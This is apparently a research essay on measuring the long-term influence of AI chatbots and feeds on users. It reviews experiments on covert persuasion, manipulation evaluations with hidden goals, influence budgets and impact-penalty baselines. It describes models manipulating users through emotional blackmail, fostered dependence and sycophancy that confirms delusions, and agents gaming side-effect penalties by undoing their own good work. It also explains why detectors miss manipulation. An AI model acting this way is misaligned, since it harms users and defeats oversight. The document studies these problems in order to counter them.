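Eight weeks of covert arguments produced an effect of 0.034 SD, but a survey at the end can't show whether the effect would have kept growing. If it grew at the same rate, it would reach about 0.22 SD after a year and match the effect of the single open conversation after about twenty months. But if most of each argument's effect faded within days, 0.034 SD might already be the maximum. Surveying people halfway through would help in principle, but distinguishing 0.017 SD from 0.034 SD would probably take tens of thousands of participants.

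Averages from a few thousand people also reveal little about rare harms. If a chatbot caused a serious delusion in one user in ten thousand, a trial with 981 people would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including one such user. Even if nobody among the 3,160 people in the covert persuasion experiment was seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as about one in a thousand. The typical participant in the trial by Fang and colleagues also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, while Allan Brooks talked to one for hours.

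Longer experiments lose participants, and those who remain may be the ones the system suits. Companies can change a feed's algorithm during a study without telling the researchers, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, and few chatbot models stay in use for years. A five-year experiment would therefore test a series of different systems.

People who have never used AI are also becoming harder to find, so Zhao and colleagues expect experiments on new users to become more difficult and recommend taking AI away from existing users instead. Their own results show that this can reveal effects that end when people stop using AI. But the X experiment suggests that switching a system off can miss influence that has already become part of someone's life.

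## Small effects across a large population

Most of the experiments that lasted weeks found average effects too small for a participant to notice. Effects this small can still matter to a group, because some outcomes depend on the combined actions of many people. Two experiments that Facebook ran more than a decade ago are the standard examples.

### Votes and moods on Facebook

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook experimented on every American adult who opened the site. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) report that about 60 million people saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

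The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the message with the pictures than among those who saw no message, so Facebook had to show it to about 250 people to gain one voter directly. The message had no effect without the pictures. Bond and colleagues estimate that it brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. The direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, so these totals are rough. But Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 and again found higher turnout (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

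For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. A trial would need about a quarter of a million people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.39 points, so a trial with a few thousand participants would probably miss an effect large enough to decide an election that close.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts with positive words from one group of users and some posts with negative words from another, changing the feeds of 689,003 people in total (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations.

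This is weak evidence about moods. The software counted words, so "not happy" would count as positive, and people may match the tone of what they read without feeling any different. The experiment also caused an ethical controversy. Verma wrote on behalf of the journal in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

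Kramer and his co-authors pointed out that even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions on Facebook every day. That total is large because the population is huge. If writing one fewer cheerful word per thousand makes nobody worse off, it may not be harmful when millions of people do it. Small effects on voting are different, because a few hundred votes can change who governs everyone.

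### Why a shared lean does not cancel out

Suppose a chatbot shifts each user's opinion by an amount with variance σ², and the shifts of any two users have correlation r, which is zero or more. The variance of the average shift among N users is

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N

The formula comes from adding N individual variances and N(N − 1) cross-terms of rσ² each, then dividing by N². As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first term, rσ², stays the same, so the variance of the average can't fall below rσ².

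If the correlation between users' shifts, r, is 0, the typical average shift among a million users is a thousandth of one user's typical shift. If r is only 0.01, the typical average shift is a tenth of one user's, the same as among a hundred independent users. Adding another billion users would barely reduce it.

Shifts among users of the same model are correlated because the same lean influences them all. If users were spread evenly across ten models with unrelated leans, r would fall to a tenth of its value.

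In a hypothetical election, 4 million of the 10 million voters discuss the race with a chatbot. The conversations lead 1% of those users, or 40,000 people, to switch between the two candidates. If each is equally likely to switch either way, the margin typically changes by about 400 votes. If the model has a slight lean that sends 60% of them to candidate A, the margin moves about 16,000 votes towards A, enough to reverse a defeat by 5,005,000 votes to 4,995,000. Yet the net shift is only one user in 500, and a trial would need about a million people in each group to detect it reliably.

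The lean would decide only a close election, and newspapers or campaigns might push voters the other way. To affect the result, it also has to push everyone in the same direction. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so in an evenly divided population its effects on a referendum would roughly cancel out. X's algorithm is a closer example of a consistent lean, because it moved people who switched it on in a conservative direction.

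### Harms that an average can miss

A system could harm a population by shifting everyone slightly, by severely affecting a few people, or by making everyone more alike. The table shows invented examples of all three, for a population whose opinions start with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 on a 100-point scale.

| Change | New average | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up 1 point | 51 | 20 |
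| One person in a thousand moves from 50 to 90 | 50.04 | 20.04 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 50 | 10 |

Among a billion users, one in a thousand is a million people. A trial that compares averages could easily miss the effect on them, and would show no effect if opinions became half as varied. It would be most likely to detect the one-point shift, which may be the least harmful of the three.

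### Writing assistants that lean one way

Experiments with writing assistants show how a model's lean could spread to its users. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and how they answered an attitude survey afterwards.

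*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people, in which an assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it didn't help. In one experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, and the control group's hadn't shifted since, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

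Reading the same suggestions as ordinary text had less effect than writing with them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this is because people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones it offers. They can reject any suggestion, but they may never think of the arguments it leaves out.

The researchers deliberately created the bias in these experiments, so the results don't show that commercial assistants are biased about the death penalty. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found an unrequested shift in meaning when they asked models from three companies to edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions changed the meaning a little, and in various directions. The models' edits changed it more, and in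 the same direction for all three companies.

This happened even when the researchers asked for minimal edits. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. If models from different companies lean the same way, spreading users across them will do little to reduce r.

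Abdulhai and colleagues also studied peer reviews at a large AI conference, where language models had written or heavily edited 21% of them. Scores in these reviews were a point higher on average. Because only some reviews were affected, a paper's chances of acceptance may depend partly on who reviewed it, whereas an extra point for every paper might not have changed which ones the conference accepted. The AI-written reviews also gave less weight to clarity and significance, which could change the ranking of papers even if every reviewer used AI.

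### Less varied writing and ideas

Variety can decline even when every user benefits. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar. Someone judging each story alone would have no reason to object to the model's help. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a language model to generate ideas felt more productive, but their ideas as a group became more similar.

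Having fewer distinct ideas could be a greater loss than having more uniform prose. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which scientists who used AI produced more work and received more citations, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank. Relying on the same ideas also makes people's errors more correlated, so they cancel out less in a vote or an average.

In one experiment, researchers let 55 of 100 people use a chatbot when writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took a neutral position. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without strong views may have been more willing to let it write for them.

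Measurements of similarity also depend on the baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a prominent claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. The original researchers had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so answering the same question accounted for much of the similarity. Their best-known example, that the models' metaphors for time fall into two clusters, did not hold up. Changing the prompts also made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the published evidence fails to establish the "hivemind", but they don't claim that the models are diverse.

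### Rare cases in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for severe potential:

| Type of distortion | Example | Rate |
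|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user delegates many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. These ratings measure risk, so a conversation can score highly without harming anyone. But in 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

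Complaints wouldn't reveal many of these cases. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users who had adopted distorted beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in its users, or in who leaves ratings.

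The researchers examined conversations in isolation, so they also couldn't tell how many people the rates represent. Suppose every user has 100 conversations a year. If conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs occur at random, about 7% of users will have at least one. If they all come from a few users who have no other kind of conversation, the figure is 0.08%.

Severe cases are so rare that even occasional mistakes by the classifier could distort the rates. Conversations with moderate potential to distort beliefs were about five times as common, so mislabelling one in ten of those as severe could account for about half of the severe cases. Many of the conversations also may not involve manipulation, because users usually asked for the replies, for example by asking what to do or whether they were in the wrong.

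### When models learn from people they have influenced

A model's lean could grow over time if companies train new models on what people write after using the old ones. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person makes a new, imprecise measurement, reports an overall belief to the AI, and hears the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident reports.

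Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One unit of confidence from the AI adds λ₂ to the confidence of each of N − 1 people. The AI then adds λ₁ times each person's increase to its own confidence, so after a full loop the original unit adds (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so errors in the early measurements dominate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the population's beliefs then have no chance of settling on the true value.

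With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. This makes lock-in almost certain for a chatbot with a hundred million users only if the weight the AI gives each person stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI instead averages their beliefs, so that the weights λ₁ add up to 1, lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

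People in the model also never talk to each other or learn to discount the AI, and the AI has no other source of evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data could prevent lock-in, but they don't settle how strong those forces are.

They also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about political questions. The simulated people ended up with similar and fairly extreme views. But the same language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both the people and the authority, so the agreement may partly reflect the model's leanings.

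The researchers measured the variety of ideas in messages that 167,062 real users sent to ChatGPT models over a year through a site called WildChat. The variety of ideas about morality, politics or religion fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

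Even a real drop in the variety of topics wouldn't establish a feedback loop between models and users. A new version that was better at certain tasks could change what people asked about, even if its developers hadn't trained it on data from people influenced by the old one. Variety of topics also doesn't measure variety of opinions, since two people who both ask about abortion may disagree about it. Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as early-stage.

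Giving each user a personalised model could preserve some differences between people. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) examines when this would work for writing styles. But Qiu and colleagues warn that personalising models may only replace one large echo chamber of beliefs with many small ones.

### Manipulating a population without manipulating anyone in it

Suppose the chatbot in the election example gave every voter accurate reasons but mentioned the arguments for candidate A slightly more often. Each voter would have weighed the reasons and decided freely, but the chatbot would still have changed the result.

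The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) that someone can steer a group without changing anyone's mind, by arranging the choice so that people's existing preferences produce the desired result. For example, a town committee might have one majority that prefers a park to a library, another that prefers the library to a pool, and a third that prefers the pool to the park. If every member votes sincerely, a chair who wants the pool can get it by holding a vote between the park and the library, then putting the winning park against the pool. Starting with a different pair would produce a different winner.

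In 2014, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described how Facebook could steer an election by showing its voting message only to people likely to support its preferred candidate. He called this *digital gerrymandering*. The message would be true, and anyone who voted because of it would do so for their own reasons. As with the clothes shop, the manipulation would lie in the policy for choosing who sees the message. In the actual experiment, Facebook chose the recipients at random.

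*Playing with the dials of belief* considers a well-intentioned change that makes assistants more soothing in political conversations. If their training had treated anger about policing as abusive more often than anger about taxes, the change could mute anger about policing and leave anger about taxes intact. This could alter which problems the public takes seriously, even if no chatbot argued for either side.

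One objection is that a population has no mind whose reasoning a manipulator could bypass. If every voter reasoned freely, nobody was manipulated, even if the result is unwelcome. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. He was writing about property, but his principle supports a similar conclusion about influence. Newspapers and speeches have also long pushed many voters in the same direction, and most people accept this as part of democracy.

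However, Nozick allowed an exception. He thought nobody may acquire all the world's drinkable water, even by buying it from people who each owned their share legitimately. The sellers may not have been cheated, but the purchases together leave everyone else without water. Parfit's torturers raise the same problem for anyone who judges each act by its effect on one person.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that when citizens vote independently, their individual differences cancel out and the vote can express the general will. Factions prevent this, he thought, because they leave too few independent opinions. If millions of chatbot users shared a lean, they could have the same effect as a faction without knowing they belonged to one.

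The case for calling this manipulation is strongest when someone chooses a policy for its effect on the result and hides it from the voters. The voters have then lost control of a decision that belonged to them jointly, even if each still controlled her own vote. An accidental lean could change the result just as much. But if the chatbot would have behaved the same way even if its lean had no effect on the election, it is more like a faulty voting machine than a manipulator.

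## Checks that cover whole histories

Researchers can detect a slight lean by comparing many users, and slow drift by following the same users over time. Some tests of manipulation now involve thousands of people, but they rarely follow anyone for longer than one conversation.

### What current tests measure

The evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues, which Google DeepMind released in March 2026, is one of the largest. Its 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, formed a view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option, and the rest read cards that favoured one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave the other version the same goal without that instruction and told it not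 to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, the first version used such cues in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Yet the researchers often found no significant difference in how much the two versions changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. Training a model to use fewer cues might therefore not make it less influential. The researchers measured people's beliefs straight after a single conversation of five or more turns, so they didn't measure how effects might build up over many conversations.

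In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how manipulation changes during a conversation. They ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios in which GPT-4o played the user, and had GPT-4o score each conversation for 15 strategies. Obfuscation and sycophantic answers were more common in the early turns, while fabrication and false claims of authority peaked in the middle. Emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent came mainly at the end. An evaluator who read only the opening replies would have missed most of these. But each conversation had only four turns, so the early, middle and late stages span a short history.

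The simulated users also seem much easier to predict than real ones. In *CogManip*, the models' manipulation scores correlated at −0.89 with a measure of how well the simulated user resisted. The correlation is that strong partly because each data point averaged 200 conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,035 real people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The model often had a hidden incentive. People rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns.

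The researchers then applied nine scores from existing detectors of manipulative or persuasive text. Eight had correlations with the size of the belief change between −0.05 and 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, so it explained about 2% of the variation. Shen and colleagues point out that a detector can still be good at finding manipulative language, which is a different task from predicting belief change.

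Language models did better when asked to predict the belief change directly, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.46. But even GPT-4o, which had the highest correlation, was only slightly more accurate than assuming that nobody would change their mind. Its predictions were wrong by 14.3 points on average, compared with about 16 for that assumption.

### Three baselines for one drifting user

A check on a whole history needs a baseline to compare the user's present beliefs with. Suppose a woman starts out undecided about whether her friends can be trusted. Each week, her log-odds that they can't be trusted rise by 0.1. Her assistant's reassurance adds 0.06, and events that would have happened anyway, such as a friend failing to repay a loan, add 0.04. After 20 weeks, she is 88% confident that her friends can't be trusted. Without the assistant, she would have been 69% confident.

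An evaluator decides to raise an alarm if her belief moves by more than 0.2 in a week or by more than 1 in total.

| Baseline | Change after 20 weeks (log-odds) | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief a week earlier | 0.1 | Never |
| Her belief at the start | 2.0 | Week 11 |
| Her belief if she had never used the assistant | 1.2 | Week 17 |

As with the cups of coffee, comparing each week with the one before never catches the drift, but comparing her with her starting point does. However, the second comparison would raise an alarm in week 26 even if the assistant had no effect, because events alone would have moved her by more than 1 by then. To stay within the limit, the assistant would have to talk her out of things she had learned for herself.

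The last comparison isolates the assistant's effect, but nobody can observe the 69%. A randomised trial could estimate only the average effect on people like her.

Researchers who try to stop AI agents from disrupting their surroundings face the same choice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how each baseline can create a bad incentive. In one of its examples, an agent walks through a restaurant with a sushi conveyor belt. If its designers penalise irreversible departures from the starting state, the agent takes a dish off the belt so that a customer can't eat it. This baseline would give a news feed a similar incentive to stop its users from changing their minds on their own.

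The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, the equivalent of life without the assistant. It gives the agent no reason to interfere with the sushi, but it can lead to *offsetting*. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. Its best plan is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a tutoring system with this baseline could earn its reward for teaching a pupil fractions and then reduce its penalty by confusing her again.

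The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent incurs a penalty for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. Changes that the agent didn't cause don't count, so the assistant's penalty would be 0.06 a week instead of 0.1. The drift would still pass if the evaluator only limited each week's penalty. She would have to add the penalties up, which gives the correct total of 1.2 after 20 weeks.

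In its simple form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing has broken yet. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes it on the belt, so it doesn't count the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare simulated futures with and without the action. Recommending a post that leads someone to follow an activist is similar, since most of the effect comes from later posts. The method avoided interference and offsetting in small simulated worlds, but a person's future is much harder to simulate.

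### Predicting drift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to make such predictions for feeds. They start with records of what a feed offered each user and what she chose. A neural network learns to infer her preferences from her past choices and to predict her next one, so it also learns how preferences change in response to a feed. Designers can then test a new recommender on simulated users before any real person uses it. They treat each predicted choice as if it had happened, predict the next one, and repeat to see where preferences end up.

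The designers still have to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name a few *safe shifts*, which they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalise departures from them. They don't try to define good changes. One safe shift is to keep the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if a recommender chose items at random, which stands in for life without a recommender. A company could observe this change by giving some users a random feed. But the result would depend on what the site contains, and a random selection from a site full of conspiracy videos would not be neutral.

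Let xₜ be the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ her preferences at that point, and vₜ the preferences she would have had under a safe shift. The distance from the safe shift is the expected value of

Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ)

where each product measures how much someone with those preferences values the item. The distance is large if she enjoys what she now chooses but would not have enjoyed it otherwise. Bob, who came to like conspiracy content, would add 200 at every step, because he now rates it at 100 and would originally have rated it at −100.

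The researchers trained some recommenders only to maximise engagement and others to score well under all three sets of preferences at once. The table shows how much simulated users valued what they chose.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
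| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender was the most engaging, but users would have found its choices worthless by their initial standards. The penalty more than doubled the sum but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that cut slight, but a company might disagree. The penalised recommender was trained to increase this same sum, so its high score shows that the training worked, but not that these are the right safe shifts.

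Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used only what the network had learned from past data, the penalised recommender still scored far higher, 15.52 against 3.36. However, the network had estimated the worse recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the two correctly, but an evaluator applying a fixed standard could have passed a recommender that should have failed. The users were all simulated, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from changing people's preferences.

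### How an influence budget would work

An influence budget would apply to a system already in use, one user at a time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on both the largest shift in a single step and the total shift over a given period, measured against a baseline policy. A chatbot could apply the total limit, B, in three steps:

1. Before sending a reply, estimate how far it would move the user's belief compared with a neutral reply, given everything she has already read.
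2. Add this estimate to a running total for that belief.
3. Send the reply if the total stays within B. Otherwise, leave the subject alone or choose a reply that restores some balance.

If B is 1 and each reassurance about the quarrel moves the user by 0.06, the assistant can send 16 of them but has to do something else instead of sending a seventeenth.

The designer must also decide whether pushes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the assistant sends thirty replies that support the user's view and thirty that support her friends' view, each with an effect of 0.06. If opposite pushes cancel, the total is 0. If they don't, the total is 3.6, more than three times the budget, even though the discussion was fair. Letting them cancel seems right for a limit on where the user ends up. But the system could then persuade her more than the limit allows by sending weak counterarguments whose effect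 it overestimates.

Restoring balance takes more than adding an opposing view. Li and colleagues cite evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they warn against assistants that become confrontational whenever a conversation gets repetitive. They suggest that assistants leave uncertain questions open and invite the user to consider alternatives.

Another option is to tell the user what is happening. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that labels manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies and keeps a summary of them across the conversation. In an experiment with 488 people, those who used it moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden objective. Most of the 12 people who tried an earlier version ignored a detailed running record but found a short summary easier to follow. But a summary of tactics would contain little about sixty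 honest reassurances, so it would also need to include the direction of the replies.

### Where the budget breaks down

Estimating how much each reply influences the user is the least reliable step. The log-odds model by Mehta and colleagues keeps a similar running total, but it tracks what people write rather than what they believe. Small biases in the estimates also add up. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o underestimated belief change by an average of 1.3 points per conversation. This bias is far smaller than the model's typical error, but it accumulates over many conversations, while random errors tend to cancel. If the belief changes lasted, the running total would be about 25 points too low after 20 conversations.

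Good teaching also counts against the budget. Someone who asks about vaccine safety and goes from 50% to 99% confidence in the truth has moved by 4.6 in log-odds, more than four times the limit in the example. The designer could exempt replies that give good reasons, but then someone would have to judge each reply separately, and a chatbot that selects only agreeable truths would pass that test. It may be better to let users set their own limits, with a high one for mathematics and a low one for opinions about their family. This would work only if they chose the limits before the system had much influence on them.

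A budget also covers only one system's record of one account. A user with three assistants, each allowed to move her by 1, could go from 50% to 95% confidence without any of them exceeding its limit. Starting a new account would also reset the total to zero without changing her beliefs.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses resets and other safeguards mathematically. It represents a system's influence over a user as a level ε between 0 and 1. A check at deployment can certify that ε is low on the first day, but does nothing to stop it from growing afterwards. Resetting the relationship from time to time still leaves influence free to grow between resets. Within a session of τ steps, it can reach

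1 − (1 − η)^(τ−1) × (1 − ε₀)

where ε₀ is the influence left after the reset and η is the largest share of the remaining gap that growing rapport can close at each step. With invented values of 0.2 for ε₀ and 0.05 for η, influence can reach 82% within a session of 30 steps. Even if the reset removed all earlier influence, it could reach 77%. Frequent resets therefore offer little protection to someone who talks to a chatbot for seven hours at a time, as Allan Brooks may have done.

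### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described a check that carries information from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. A specially trained model writes *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can then recognise that an ordinary-looking question has a different meaning when it comes from a user who described a plan to hurt someone last week. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

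OpenAI tested ChatGPT on difficult conversations modeled on high-risk cases. Within long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI doesn't give the original rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

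The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where the danger also lies in what a user might do. The quarrel case wouldn't trigger a note, because the user never threatens anyone. The summaries also record signs of risk in what users write, while a check for drift would have to record what ChatGPT does to them over time.

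Such a record would intrude much further on privacy. An influence budget would require a file on what each user believes about her friends, her health and politics, and on how easily each belief changes, which is just the information a manipulator would want. If companies shared the file, they could track influence across a user's separate accounts, but more people would have access to it.

Li and colleagues argue that safety over long histories must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, obtaining consent, limiting how long companies keep the data, and giving users visible controls. A narrow check could follow some of this advice by keeping only a running total on the user's device and deleting the messages behind it, but this would make the total harder for outsiders to verify.

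### Measuring people over months

Trials could provide the missing measurements, but the number of participants they need grows rapidly as effects get smaller. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ between two groups takes about 16(σ/Δ)² people in each, where σ is the standard deviation. Belief changes in the study by Shen and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 310 people per group, and an effect a tenth as large would take a hundred times as many, or 31,000. Suppose a developer wants to keep total influence below 5 points over 100 exchanges by certifying that each one moves users by less than 0.05 points. Testing a single exchange would take about 3.1 million people per group. Measuring the total effect of all 100 exchanges would take only about 310 per group, if the standard deviation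 stayed the same.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) proposes ways to make such long studies routine. It calls on researchers to develop measures of how people change, collect conversations that span months, and train models to account for long-term effects. Elapsed time matters as well as the number of messages. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, but one who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be at greater risk. The two histories can contain the same number of words, and language models are often poor at tracking the time between messages.

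Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of study because each has serious gaps. Randomised trials can establish causes, but they usually last only weeks, and people who know researchers are reading their chats may behave differently. Records of ordinary use cover more people and longer periods, but companies hold most of them. Some users now donate their chat histories to researchers, which improves access but doesn't help establish causes. Researchers can use simulations to explore dangerous conversations without harming anyone, but simulated people become less realistic over long periods, and simulations can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data.

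Better data would also let evaluators look for turning points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from clinical research that track how fast someone is changing and whether the change is speeding up. In the model of a truthful but sycophantic chatbot, for example, a user whose belief in the truth fell below 29% tended to keep moving away from the truth. An evaluator who knew of such a threshold could watch for users approaching it, instead of treating every change of the same size as equally serious.

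Li and colleagues would ask for more evidence from a personal adviser that remembers its users than from a tool for a single task. They also want companies to state which configurations and groups of users they tested, and for how long. A company could then claim that its assistant had shown no harmful effect on adults over eight weeks with memory switched off, and customers would know that nobody had tested it with memory on.

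Mitchell and colleagues' proposal for training is riskier than their proposals for measurement. They suggest estimating users' psychological state from their writing and using the estimates as feedback for the model. This could discourage replies that please someone today and harm her over a year. But it would also reward the model for changing its users over long periods, and the easiest way to raise the score might be to change how users write about their lives. Researchers would be more likely to notice this if they kept some measures, such as interviews with users or reports from their friends, out of training.
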